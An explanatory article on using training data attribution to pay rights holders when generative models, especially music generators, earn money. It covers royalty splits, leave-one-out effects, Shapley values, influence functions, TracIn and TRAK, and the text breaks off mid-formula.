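# Training data attribution as a basis for paying rights holders

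## How a royalty based on training data would work

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a generative model's output. A generative model is a computer program that makes new text, images or music after its developer has trained it on a large collection of existing works. Some music companies and collecting societies (organisations that license songs for writers and publishers and pass on the fees) now want to pay royalties based on these estimates. When a model produces a song that earns money, the owners of the works that contributed most to it would each get a share. Music has become the main testing ground, probably because the industry already uses formulas to divide large sums among many owners.

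### What a streaming service counts

Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue as royalties. Around four-fifths of that goes to the owners of recordings, typically through a record label or distributor, and one-fifth to the owners of compositions, meaning songwriters and their publishers. Spotify divides royalties by share of streams rather than paying a fixed price per play. If an artist accounts for 1% of a country's streams in a month, the artist's label or distributor receives 1% of that month's recording royalties there. Labels, publishers and collecting societies then pay artists and writers under their own contracts. Spotify put its total payments for 2025 at more than $11 billion, according to *Music matters*, an article in the International Bar Association's Global Insight.

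People dispute this system. SoundCloud and Deezer divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played, and Spotify has to remove faked streams. But there is little doubt about what the formula counts, because a server logs each time a listener plays a particular recording.

YouTube has a harder job because its users upload videos containing other people's music. Its Content ID system compares each soundtrack with a library of audio fingerprints and measures the music's contribution by how long it plays (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, *Computational Copyright*, 2023). The system makes false matches, but these videos contain a recording to find, whereas a generated song usually doesn't. There are exceptions. In *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a case between the German collecting society and a song-generating company, the court held that songs the model had memorised and reproduced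 infringed copyright, though the judgment is not yet final. A royalty on training data is meant for the ordinary case, where the generated song contains nothing recognisable from the training data.

### How training mixes the works together

A modern generative model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The weights start out random, and at that stage the model produces nothing meaningful, as the U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). During training, the developer's software takes a batch of examples, computes the model's predictions for them, measures the error in those predictions, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this step a great many times.

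*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) works through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open music generator. An encoder cuts each second of sound into 50 frames and turns every frame into four tokens. A token can take any of 2,048 values. A second of music is therefore 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip is 6,000. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the clip. A model guessing at random gives the right token a probability of 1 in 2,048, which adds about 7.6 to the loss, while a probability of one half adds about 0.7. Other music generators train on a different task, removing noise from a recording, but training adjusts the model in the same way.

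The software finds the adjustment from the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the loss on an example. Training moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch

Training subtracts every work's gradient from the same weights, so the weights hold only a running total, with no record of what each work contributed. A developer could log every update, but the log would not settle how much each work contributed, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and so on every work that came before. Removing one ballad from an early batch would slightly change all the later steps. Works also overlap. If two songwriters use much the same chords and phrasing, removing either one's work may change the model very little, even though removing both changes it a good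 deal.

Defining a work's contribution requires a comparison with a hypothetical model trained without it. Deng and colleagues define a piece's contribution to a generated song as the change in the song's likelihood when the developer retrains the model without that piece. Other definitions exist, and the choice affects who gets paid. Retraining a large model once for every work in its training set would cost far too much, so researchers rely on estimates.

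Fine-tuning is a further complication. It trains an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the same weights again. The model that earns the money may therefore differ a good deal from the one the main training run produced.

### One song through the payment chain

Suppose a user asks a music service for a slow country ballad, and the resulting song brings in one dollar for distribution. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, name four parties to such a payment. The rights holder owns a work in the training data. The developer trains and runs the model. The user receives the output. A third-party attributor, independent of the developer, measures which training works influenced the song and assigns the money. Where songwriters license collectively, a fifth party, the collecting society, negotiates with the developer and distributes the payments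 it receives.

The attributor needs a list of the training works, copies of them, the generated song, and the exact model that made it. Even the list can be hard to get. Of 105 entries in Modrzejewski and colleagues' comparison tables of music generators, 43 describe the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Suno has told a court that its data included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, as NPR reported in *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

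The attributor then computes an attribution score for each work on the list, which represents the work's contribution to this song. A formula called the payout rule converts the scores into shares of money. The table applies two possible rules to invented scores for three works. The last column splits the proportional payment between recording and composition at Spotify's four-to-one ratio.

| Training work | Score | Paid in proportion to score | Top two works paid equally | Proportional payment: recording / composition |
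|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60¢ | 50¢ | 48¢ / 12¢ |
| B | 3 | 30¢ | 50¢ | 24¢ / 6¢ |
| C | 1 | 10¢ | nothing | 8¢ / 2¢ |

Changing the rule gives Work B 20 cents more, although its score is the same. A real training set may hold millions of works, most with tiny scores, so some cut-off seems likely. Spotify has had a similar cut-off since April 2024. It pays no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past year, because tens of millions of them were each earning about three cents a month.

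The four-to-one split is borrowed, and it is unclear whether it suits a royalty based on training data. A generated song might owe its harmony to one composition and its guitar sound to somebody else's recording. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, found that they could separate the two in a generator that takes recordings as prompts. Swapping the recording that sets an instrument's sound changed the timbre but not the harmony, while swapping the accompanying music changed the harmony but not the timbre. They count timbre as the recording's contribution and harmony as the composition's. However, their experiment concerned music supplied during generation, and an ordinary attribution score for a training work does not separate these contributions.

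Somebody also has to combine the scores for individual tracks to work out each payment, because most payees own a catalogue of many works. Complete Music Update (2026) pointed out that a method from Sony scores individual tracks, and that getting from those scores to "30% Beatles, 10% Queen" takes much more work.

The scores can come from four kinds of method. Gradient-based influence methods use the gradients of the generated song and of each training work to estimate how the output would have changed without that work. Similarity methods turn every work into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar works close together, and score the training works by their closeness to the output. Text matching searches the training data for passages that the output repeats word for word. Unlearning methods, such as Sony's, train the model further so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain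 data, then check which training works the change affects most.

Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a generator that accepts only registered recordings as prompts and logs which ones went into each song. The log provides something close to a play count for the prompts, but it does not cover the training data's contribution to the song.

### Schemes and doubts

Payment schemes based on attribution have started to appear, although researchers do not yet agree that the measurement works. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM licensed a start-up called Songfox, which will use Sureel's attribution technology to trace outputs back to human works, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. The licence requires third-party attribution, and STIM promises to pay songwriters both for training and for the use of outputs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first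 collective AI music licence*. In July 2026 the Canadian society SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, announced that it would list Musical AI as an approved attribution provider, whose reports can be used in royalty calculations (ArtistDirect, *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music*, 2026). Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes payment as something that will happen eventually.

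Musical AI, which sells attribution, advertises "precise percentage breakdowns" of what influenced an output, Global News reported. LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide don't use attribution and instead split money by each owner's share of the dataset, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*. SourceAudio's president, Drew Silverstein, says in *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* that attribution is "flawed in AI" and that he prefers a price negotiated at the point of training.

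Deng and colleagues are among the more hopeful researchers. They tested two gradient-based methods on models that generate written notes rather than audio, and found that the estimates correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining. Kim and colleagues say that influence estimates are not yet reliable enough for royalties. Most of them work for Neutune, the company behind the generator that logs its prompts, so they have an interest in the answer, but others share their concern. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared scores for whole catalogues with the effect of leaving each catalogue out of training. In their audio experiment, with 22 catalogues, the scores were so noisy that a fixed fee was the better contract for nearly every creator. Four of the six researchers also worked on *Computational Copyright*. The two findings are compatible, since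 scores can correlate with the results of retraining and still be too imprecise to base payments on.

The money at stake partly explains the hurry. Suno's chief executive said in February 2026 that the company had passed two million paying subscribers. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, projects that generative music could bring in close to $17 billion a year by 2028, though it is not a neutral party.

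### What "reliable enough" has to cover

Existing royalty systems are also inexact. The law firm Venable points out in *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) that music markets already rely on samples, proxies and reporting thresholds, and it proposes a "fit-for-purpose" standard for AI attribution. That standard seems right but incomplete, because fitness for paying people has several parts, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

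Scores should rank contributors in the correct order. Kim and colleagues cite work in which the same training tracks scored highest for quite different songs, which suggests that a high score sometimes reflects the method more than the music. Scores should also be the correct size, a property known as calibration. If three catalogues deserve 50, 30 and 20 cents of a dollar and a method awards them 98, 1.5 and 0.5, the order is correct, but the first catalogue gets nearly double its share and the other two get almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of methods that ranked creators similarly even though their scores differed by orders of magnitude. Dividing payment in proportion to scores cancels the error if every score is too large by the same factor, but not if the factor varies between catalogues or the contract pays a set rate per unit of score.

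Attribution can also be unstable, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so the same data can yield different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, criticise traditional attribution methods for ignoring this. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that such randomness often masks the influence of a single example. *f-INE* (2025), a paper on a statistical test for influence of the same name, describes current estimates as extremely sensitive to it. A royalty arguably concerns only the model that made the song, and *MAGIC* (2025) addresses that narrower problem by estimating the effect of an example on one particular trained model, with the randomness held fixed so that it no longer counts as error. Even if that estimate were perfect,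 a label could receive less money after the developer retrained on exactly the same works, and it would have some reason to call that arbitrary.

Payment also gives people a motive to manipulate attribution scores. Keating and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 copyright-free books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed money. They then trained it further on those 15 while making it unlearn the rest. Under one attribution method, the authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26; under another, it fell only to 60. The model still wrote in the authors' styles, but its accuracy at predicting unseen passages of their text dropped from 68% to 48%. A developer would therefore have saved on royalties but ended up with a worse model, which could discourage this kind of manipulation.

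Finally, outsiders have to be able to check the result. A disputed stream count can be checked against a log, but an attribution score usually comes from a calculation on the model's weights, which creators cannot reproduce without access to the model, as Zhang and colleagues note. An auditor with that access could repeat the calculation to confirm that the attributor did it correctly, but this would not show whether the score matches the work's real effect. The direct test of that is to retrain the model without the work, which Kim and colleagues describe as rarely feasible at scale.

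## Deciding what a royalty should measure

Retraining a model without a work shows how much the model depends on that work, but a royalty could be based on other kinds of contribution. A songwriter might say she contributed because the model would be worse without her songs, because her songs and others like them taught it a style, because the output sounds like her, or because the user picked one of her songs as a reference. All four claims are reasonable, but each requires a different measurement, and the choice of measurement often changes who gets paid.

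### Removing one work at a time

The retraining comparison that Deng and colleagues use to define contribution gives the leave-one-out effect. It is a subtraction, and it works for a whole catalogue as well as for a single work:

leave-one-out effect of work i = v(all works) − v(all works except i)

Here v is a value function, which assigns a number to the model trained on a particular set of works. Deng and colleagues use the logarithm of the generated song's probability, given the user's prompt. A positive effect means the song would have been less likely without work i.

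A major advantage of this definition is that attributions can be tested by experiment. If two attributors disagree about a work, they could, with enough money, retrain the model without that work and compare the results, instead of judging by ear.

Measuring a work by the effect of removing it can undervalue works that overlap. Suppose songs A and A' are near-duplicates and song B is unlike either. Training on A, A' or both gives a model worth 6, training on B alone gives one worth 4, and training on all three gives one worth 10. If the developer removes A, training on A' and B still gives a model worth 10, so A's effect is 0. The same is true of A'. Removing B lowers the value to 6, so B's effect is 4. The three effects add up to 4, although the model is worth 10.

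The other 6 is the value of having at least one of the A songs. The model loses this value only if both are removed, and leave-one-out removes one song at a time, so neither gets credit for it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) object in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that this could unjustly leave both owners with nothing, and they point out that duplicates are common in training data. Rescaling the scores to pay out the full 10 makes the problem worse, because all of it then goes to B.

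Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker who can add $120 to the value of an apartment only if all three take part. Removing any one of them loses the whole $120, so leave-one-out credits each of them with $120, for a total of $360.

A developer needs at least one of A and A', but gains nothing by adding A if it already has A'. A sensible buyer wouldn't pay for data that adds nothing, which is a reason to pay nothing for A. The same reasoning holds for A', and applying it to both would leave the developer paying nothing for data it needs.

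### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published another way to divide a joint gain. If the works join the training set one at a time, each gets credit for the value it adds when it joins. A work's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to A' | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A', B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
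| A, B, A' | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A', A, B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A', B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, A, A' | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A', A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

Whichever A song arrives first collects the 6, and each comes first half the time. The payments add up to 10. The usual formula reaches the same result by grouping the orders according to which works came earlier:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

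In this formula, φᵢ is the Shapley value of work i, n is the number of works, S is a group of works that does not include i, and |S| is the size of that group. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the works in S arrive before i. For song A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for A' alone, 1/6 for B alone and 1/3 for A' and B together. A adds 6, 0, 6 and 0 to the values of those groups, so its Shapley value is 2 + 1 = 3.

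Wang and colleagues favour the Shapley value because no other rule has all four of these properties. The payments add up to the total value. Two works that add the same amount to every group receive the same payment, and a work that adds nothing to any group receives nothing. If the value comes from separate parts, such as two generated songs, a work's total payment is the sum of its payments for each part. This last property suits royalties, since a collecting society could add up a month's payments song by song.

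Whether it is fair to give A and A' 3 each depends on why they are alike. If two writers arrived at the same tune independently, an equal split seems right. If A' is a knock-off, the imitator takes half of the original writer's money, because the value function doesn't record who wrote first. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) tests a variant of the Shapley value that respects a fixed sequence among contributors. If the sequence followed release dates and A came out first, A would receive 6 and A' nothing, which is closer to how most musicians would see it. In the paper's simulated data market, the variant always gave a redundant bundle of data a value of zero. The bundle's ordinary Shapley value ranged from −0.08 to 0.14 in added accuracy, depending on how the researchers assigned values to combinations that the market's pipeline did not support.

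### A royalty based on the Shapley value

Wang and colleagues' proposal begins with a baseline model that has not trained on the owners' works. They fine-tune it on different combinations of the owners' datasets, and define the value of a combination S as

v(S) = log [ p_S(output | prompt) / p₀(output | prompt) ]

where p_S is the probability of the finished output under the model fine-tuned on S, and p₀ is its probability under the baseline. The value is therefore the extra information about this output that the owners' data supplied. Each owner then receives a share of the payment:

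share of owner i = φᵢ / (sum of all the owners' Shapley values)

Negative Shapley values count as zero, so an owner whose works made the output less likely gets nothing but owes nothing.

For images, they fine-tuned the open generator Stable Diffusion. The owners were four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) in one test and four brands in another. For text, they used a small language model and five owners, each holding one part of a large public dataset. The results were mostly reasonable. A painter's share was highest for pictures in that painter's style. For a medical abstract, the owner of the medical abstracts scored highest, and the owner of full medical papers also scored well. The owner of European Parliament proceedings, many of them not in English, had a negative value.

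These are easy cases, since few people would confuse a Rembrandt with a Picasso. Stable Diffusion had also learned from a huge collection of web images before fine-tuning, very likely including famous paintings. The shares therefore measure what fine-tuning added, and probably leave out much of what the painters had already contributed to the model.

When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands' datasets contained, the brands received nearly equal shares. The researchers take this as a sign that the method avoids lopsided payments. But the shares always add up to one, so four owners who had contributed next to nothing would still divide the entire payment. A working scheme would need to pay out less when the total contribution is small.

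Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a model for every combination of owners. Four owners need 16 models, counting the baseline, and the number doubles with each additional owner. The 22 catalogues in Zhang and colleagues' audio experiment would need more than four million models, compared with 22 retrainings for leave-one-out. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that finding even one participant's exact value is #P-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages over 64 random orders, but with 22 catalogues that could still mean more than a thousand training runs, and the paper uses stand-in models for these runs.

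Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners. They also suggest scoring a random sample of outputs and applying the average shares to the whole day's revenue, which is accurate on average as long as an output's price is unrelated to who contributed to it. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), which speeds up the calculation for ordinary prediction tasks, leaves generative models to future work because retraining them takes a lot of computation and choosing a value function for them is hard. The choice of value function may prove the harder problem to solve. Log-probability measures how likely the model is to make this exact song, but that isn't why people pay for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use it as a substitute for the revenue each combination of datasets would have earned, which is unknown.

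Somebody must also decide what share of the revenue goes to the owners. Wang and colleagues largely leave this to the developer, but they sketch a version in which the developer joins as an extra participant and every combination without the developer is worth nothing. A song then earns credit only in orders where the developer has already arrived. With songs A, A' and B, this gives the developer 6 of the 10, B 2 and the A songs 1 each, so the owners get 40%, compared with roughly two-thirds at Spotify. Before the developer joined, B earned less than the two A songs together, but now it earns the same.

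### Shapley values in American royalty rates

The Copyright Royalty Board, which sets prices for compulsory licences in the United States, praised the Shapley value method in 2015 and relied on it in music rate decisions published in 2019 and 2023, according to the Cato Institute article. Gans (2018), in *Getting Pricing Right on Digital Music Copyright*, includes methods inspired by the Shapley value among the ways to work out what copyright holders give up by granting a licence. Gans had earlier prepared such an analysis for copyright owners in a rate case. Apple (2017), which would have had to pay the resulting rate, told the Board that Apple's own expert considered the analysis highly speculative.

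The Cato Institute article objects that the answer depends heavily on who counts as a participant. The painter, decorator and furniture maker get $40 each. If the job also needs an estate agent, each of the four gets $30. If it also needs two more painters, each of the six gets $20, and the painters' combined share doubles from $30 to $60. Training data raises the same question, since a record label could count as one participant or as a thousand artists.

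Another objection is that the Shapley value pays substitutes that a market would leave unpaid. In an example Gans used, one firm has a left glove, two firms each have a right glove, and a pair is worth $1. The left glove's owner receives two-thirds of a dollar and each right glove's owner receives a sixth, whereas in a market one right glove would go unsold. This seems a good argument against using Shapley values to predict prices. The argument is weaker once training is over, because the developer has already used both A and A'.

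The last objection, that the method ignores incentives, is harder to answer. *Market Design for AI* (2026) also points out that Shapley values and influence estimates divide credit for a fixed dataset, while copyright is supposed to encourage new work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of a stronger and a weaker creator alongside the output of an AI trained on both. When the platform shares part of its AI revenue equally, the weaker creator loses all her sales but keeps supplying training data. If it instead pays creators according to how much their data improves the AI, a creator whose data adds little may leave. The model is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that the most accurate measure of contribution is always the best basis for payment.

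### Resemblance and copyright law

Paying for resemblance is simpler. An attributor can compare an output with a catalogue without access to the model, and a musician can listen to both and form an opinion. It is also closer to how American courts decide infringement. Deng and colleagues explain that these courts typically look for access to the earlier work and substantial similarity to it.

A training song can influence a generated song without resembling it. Song B, for example, might have helped teach the model how a bass line sits under a voice, and so made a generated song more likely. Deng and colleagues call such works hidden influencers, and found that similarity scores had almost no correlation with the effects of retraining. A generated song can also resemble one that was never in the training data, because thousands of songs share the same stock chord progressions.

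Copyright also protects the way a work expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for others to use. *ARIA* (2026), a paper that breaks attribution scores down by musical aspect, argues that because of this distinction, a single overall score can't serve as evidence. A high score could come from a copied melody or from genre conventions, which nobody owns.

A licence can still pay for influence, since the parties can agree to pay for whatever they like. But a rights holder with a high influence score may have no case in court, and one whose melody the model has reproduced may have a strong case whatever their score.

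### References chosen when the song is made

*Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording contributions instead of estimating them. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent group also owns a major record company. They distinguish between the training set, which the model learns from, and an inference set, a catalogue of songs that users can choose as references when they generate something. A song can be in both sets, one or neither.

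The user picks one or more songs by browsing or searching. Someone who can't name a song can describe what they want and choose from close matches suggested by a retrieval model. The system then checks what the owners have agreed to. An owner might allow a song as a general reference but not the use of its guitar sound alone, or might permit private use of the results but not commercial release. If the request passes, the model generates the new piece from the references, the system logs which songs were used, and the service pays their owners.

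The log shows with certainty which songs the user supplied, but determining how much each one shaped the result needs separate evidence, as Kim and colleagues stress. One of Morreale and colleagues' mock-ups lets the user give two references different weights, but the model may not follow those weights. A generator can also reproduce a training recording that nobody chose. Kim and colleagues checked 994 instrumental parts from their own generator and confirmed one such copy of a recording outside the log. The copy reappeared in all eight attempts to regenerate it from the same inputs. Their check left out bass and drums, and the generator makes no vocals, so the result is little evidence about full songs.

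The larger gap is that royalties based on the log pay nothing for training. If a user chooses B as the reference for a song that also draws on what the model learned from A and A', B's owner receives all the money. The creators whose recordings trained the supporting software, such as the audio encoder and the model that matches text to music, also receive nothing. Morreale and colleagues suggest paying for training data with either a flat rate or royalties based on the existing estimates of influence, as a stopgap. They think the royalties might be fairer despite the uncertainty. They also accept that some artists will earn little when users choose the references, and propose adjusting the retrieval model to favour those artists.

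Their case against measuring training contributions directly seems overstated. They argue that such methods assume a human can follow a model's reasoning. Some methods may, but the leave-one-out effect is measured by an experiment that a person can run without understanding the model's internals. The obstacle is the cost of running it.

### Passage, song or catalogue

The size of the unit also matters, because a user may put only the chorus of a generated song in a video. Deng and colleagues show that an attributor could score the chorus alone. Their proof applies to models that generate music one event, such as a note, at a time. For these models, the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its events, so a work's leave-one-out effect on the passage is the sum of its effects on the events.

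The source material can also be small. *From Generation to Attribution*, an earlier proposal from several of Kim's co-authors, stores music as short blocks and logs each use of a block for payment. This works for references because their use is logged. With training data, smaller units have effects that are harder to detect, and Wang and colleagues expect very small sources to have tiny, noisy shares.

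Zhang and colleagues measure whole catalogues over a billing period such as a month. Owners tend to license their catalogues whole, and each catalogue has one payee. For simplicity, the researchers assume that catalogues don't overlap, but real ones do. A song by three writers with different publishers, recorded for a label, belongs to four catalogues.

Grouping songs can also change who gets paid. Suppose one publisher owns both A and A'. Removing its catalogue lowers the value from 10 to 4, so the publisher's leave-one-out effect is 6. If two independent writers each owned one of the songs, neither would receive anything. A leave-one-out royalty on catalogues therefore favours concentrated ownership, because a large catalogue is more likely to contain substitutes for its own songs. The Shapley value gives the A songs 6 in total either way, although the example of the painters shows that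 grouping can change Shapley payments in other cases. An attributor also can't find a catalogue's leave-one-out effect by adding up the effects of its songs, which here sum to 0 instead of 6.

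## Estimating influence from gradients

An influence function estimates every work's leave-one-out effect from one trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea to see how much a fitted model depends on individual data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. Most gradient-based attribution methods are versions of that paper's formula that need less computation.

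### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over n examples. At that minimum the average gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss.

Removing an example outright is hard to analyse, so the derivation starts with a smaller change. Suppose the developer counts example i slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. Training now has to minimise

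average loss + ε × (loss on example i)

The old weights no longer do this, because the new term adds a gradient of ε × gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. The weights must move until the average loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. How far that is depends on how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move, which is the curvature of the loss. If the model has only one weight, the curvature is a single number h, and moving the weight by Δ changes the average gradient by about h × Δ. Setting h × Δ + ε × gᵢ equal to zero gives

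Δ ≈ −ε × gᵢ / h

Each example normally counts for 1/n of the average, so removing example i means setting ε to −1/n. The weight then moves by about gᵢ / (n × h). Finally, the loss on the output changes by roughly the output's own gradient multiplied by that movement:

change in the output's loss ≈ g_out × gᵢ / (n × h)

If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example helped to produce it.

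With many weights, the curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, H. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the effect of moving one weight on the gradient for another. Dividing by h becomes multiplying by the inverse of this table:

influence of i on the output ≈ g_outᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / n

The ᵀ indicates a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.

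Curvature represents what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Thousands of pop songs may hold the weights for a four-beat rhythm in place, so removing one barely moves them. If only a few songs contain yodelling, the curvature there is low, and removing one moves the weights much further. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a new 7, although many in fact made it less confident.

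### The formula applied to a mean

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, which is its guess for each of the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². Its gradient is θ − x, its curvature is 1, and the best weight is the mean, 5.

The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing 9 will change the weight by −4/3, or about −1.33. Removing it leaves 2 and 4, whose mean is 3, so the true change is −2.

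The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature from all three numbers, even though removing 9 takes away a third of it. When one of n numbers is removed, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change in their mean, which is two-thirds for three numbers, 99% for a hundred, and 99.9999% for a million.

Using the change in the weight to estimate the change in an output's loss adds another error. If the output is the number 6, its loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 when θ falls from 5 to 3. The formula predicts a rise of 1.33 instead of 4, partly because it treats the loss as a straight line when it is a curve. This error also shrinks as the dataset grows, because each removal moves the weight less.

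Neither error necessarily shrinks for a large catalogue. Attributors usually add up the scores of a catalogue's songs. In the example with the mean, the sum of the predictions for k of the n numbers is (n − k)/n of the true change. A label with 1% of the data would be credited with 99% of its effect on the mean, but a label with 40% of the data would be credited with only 60%. Basu, You and Feizi warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) that the usual approximation can be poor for groups of training examples. They add a correction that brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

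A small label could have the same problem if it owned nearly all the yodelling recordings, since few other songs would constrain those weights. Adding up influence scores therefore probably reduces the advantage that concentrated ownership has under a true leave-one-out royalty.

### Assumptions that fail in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the weights have one best setting and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a large neural network.

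Such a network usually has so many weights that very different settings fit the data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, where the curvature is zero and the formula divides by zero. In other directions the curvature can be negative. To avoid both problems, researchers usually use an approximation called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping.

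The choice of λ can affect who gets paid. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the contribution to the score about five and a half times smaller in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, but less than 1% smaller in a direction with a curvature of 10. Heavy damping would therefore probably move money away from owners of unusual music.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and to avoid fitting the training data too closely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that traced most of the error in influence functions to unfinished training and the lack of a single optimum. The paper explains that the damped formula instead approximates how the finished model would respond to a little more training on one song, with a penalty for changing either its weights or its predictions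 on the rest of the data.

This is a narrower question than what the model would be like if it had never trained on the song. The two answers could differ most for works that helped the model acquire a basic ability early in training. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the large reorganisations in a model that can come with a new ability, and they checked their scores only against answers to the narrower question.

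### When the order of the data matters

The influence function also ignores the order of the training examples. To see why that matters, suppose training starts with θ at 0 and takes one step for each number, with a step size of ½. Each step moves θ halfway to the next number.

| Order | θ after each step | Final θ without the 9 | Effect of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 1, 2.5, 5.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
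| 9, 4, 2 | 4.5, 4.25, 3.125 | 2 | 1.125 |

The number 9 has almost three times as much effect when it comes last.

TracIn adds up the effects of individual training steps. A step on example i lowers the output's loss by about the step size times the dot product of the example's gradient and the output's gradient. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn as the sum of these terms over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. TracIn needs no Hessian, but the attributor has to keep the checkpoints and compute every gradient at each one. The sum also leaves out what later steps do to an earlier change. When 9 comes first, this kind of sum counts the whole initial movement of 4.5, although only 1.125 of it remains after the later steps.

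*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) corrects for this by multiplying the initial change by (1 − step size × curvature) for every later step. In the example this factor is ½ and two steps follow the 9, so the result is 4.5 × ½ × ½ = 1.125, the exact answer. Where the curvature is close to zero, the factor is close to one and an early effect lasts. For a real model, the calculation would need the Hessian at every later step, so the paper uses an approximation called a data value embedding.

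Developers generally shuffle their training data, so if payments are based on a score that depends on the data's order, songwriters are paid partly according to where their songs fell in the shuffle. Averaging the scores over several training runs would make payments fairer, but each extra run means training the model again.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹g_out through repeated multiplication of the Hessian by a list of numbers. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the attributor can reuse the final result for every training work. However, according to Grosse and colleagues, an accurate approximation often takes thousands of repetitions for each output.

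Grosse and colleagues instead use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the Hessian with a much smaller summary. It treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two short lists of numbers, the signals entering the layer and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC records how the numbers in each list vary together, using one table per list, and combines the two tables to estimate the layer's curvature. To correct some of the error, it then measures the curvature again along the main directions that the tables identify. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores three million, which is three times the number of weights.

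For each output, the attributor computes one gradient, adjusts it for curvature, and takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. The last step takes the most compute. The full gradients are too large to save for a whole training set, so the attributor has to recompute them, and doing this for all the data takes about as much compute as the original training.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One is to consider only the 10,000 passages whose distinctive words overlap most with those of the output. A royalty scheme that used a musical version of this filter could miss training songs that influenced the output without resembling it. The other is to compress the gradients of hundreds of outputs to fit in memory together, then go through the training data once for all of them. This would suit a collecting society that pays monthly. They used these methods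 to study models with up to 52 billion weights, although they searched only part of the training data and left out the weights in the attention layers.

### Shrinking the gradients

TRAK makes the gradients themselves smaller. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the network near its final weights by a linear model whose inputs are gradients. For a model that classifies examples, this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method with a well-established leave-one-out formula. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products. The score from one model is

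score of i = φ_outᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

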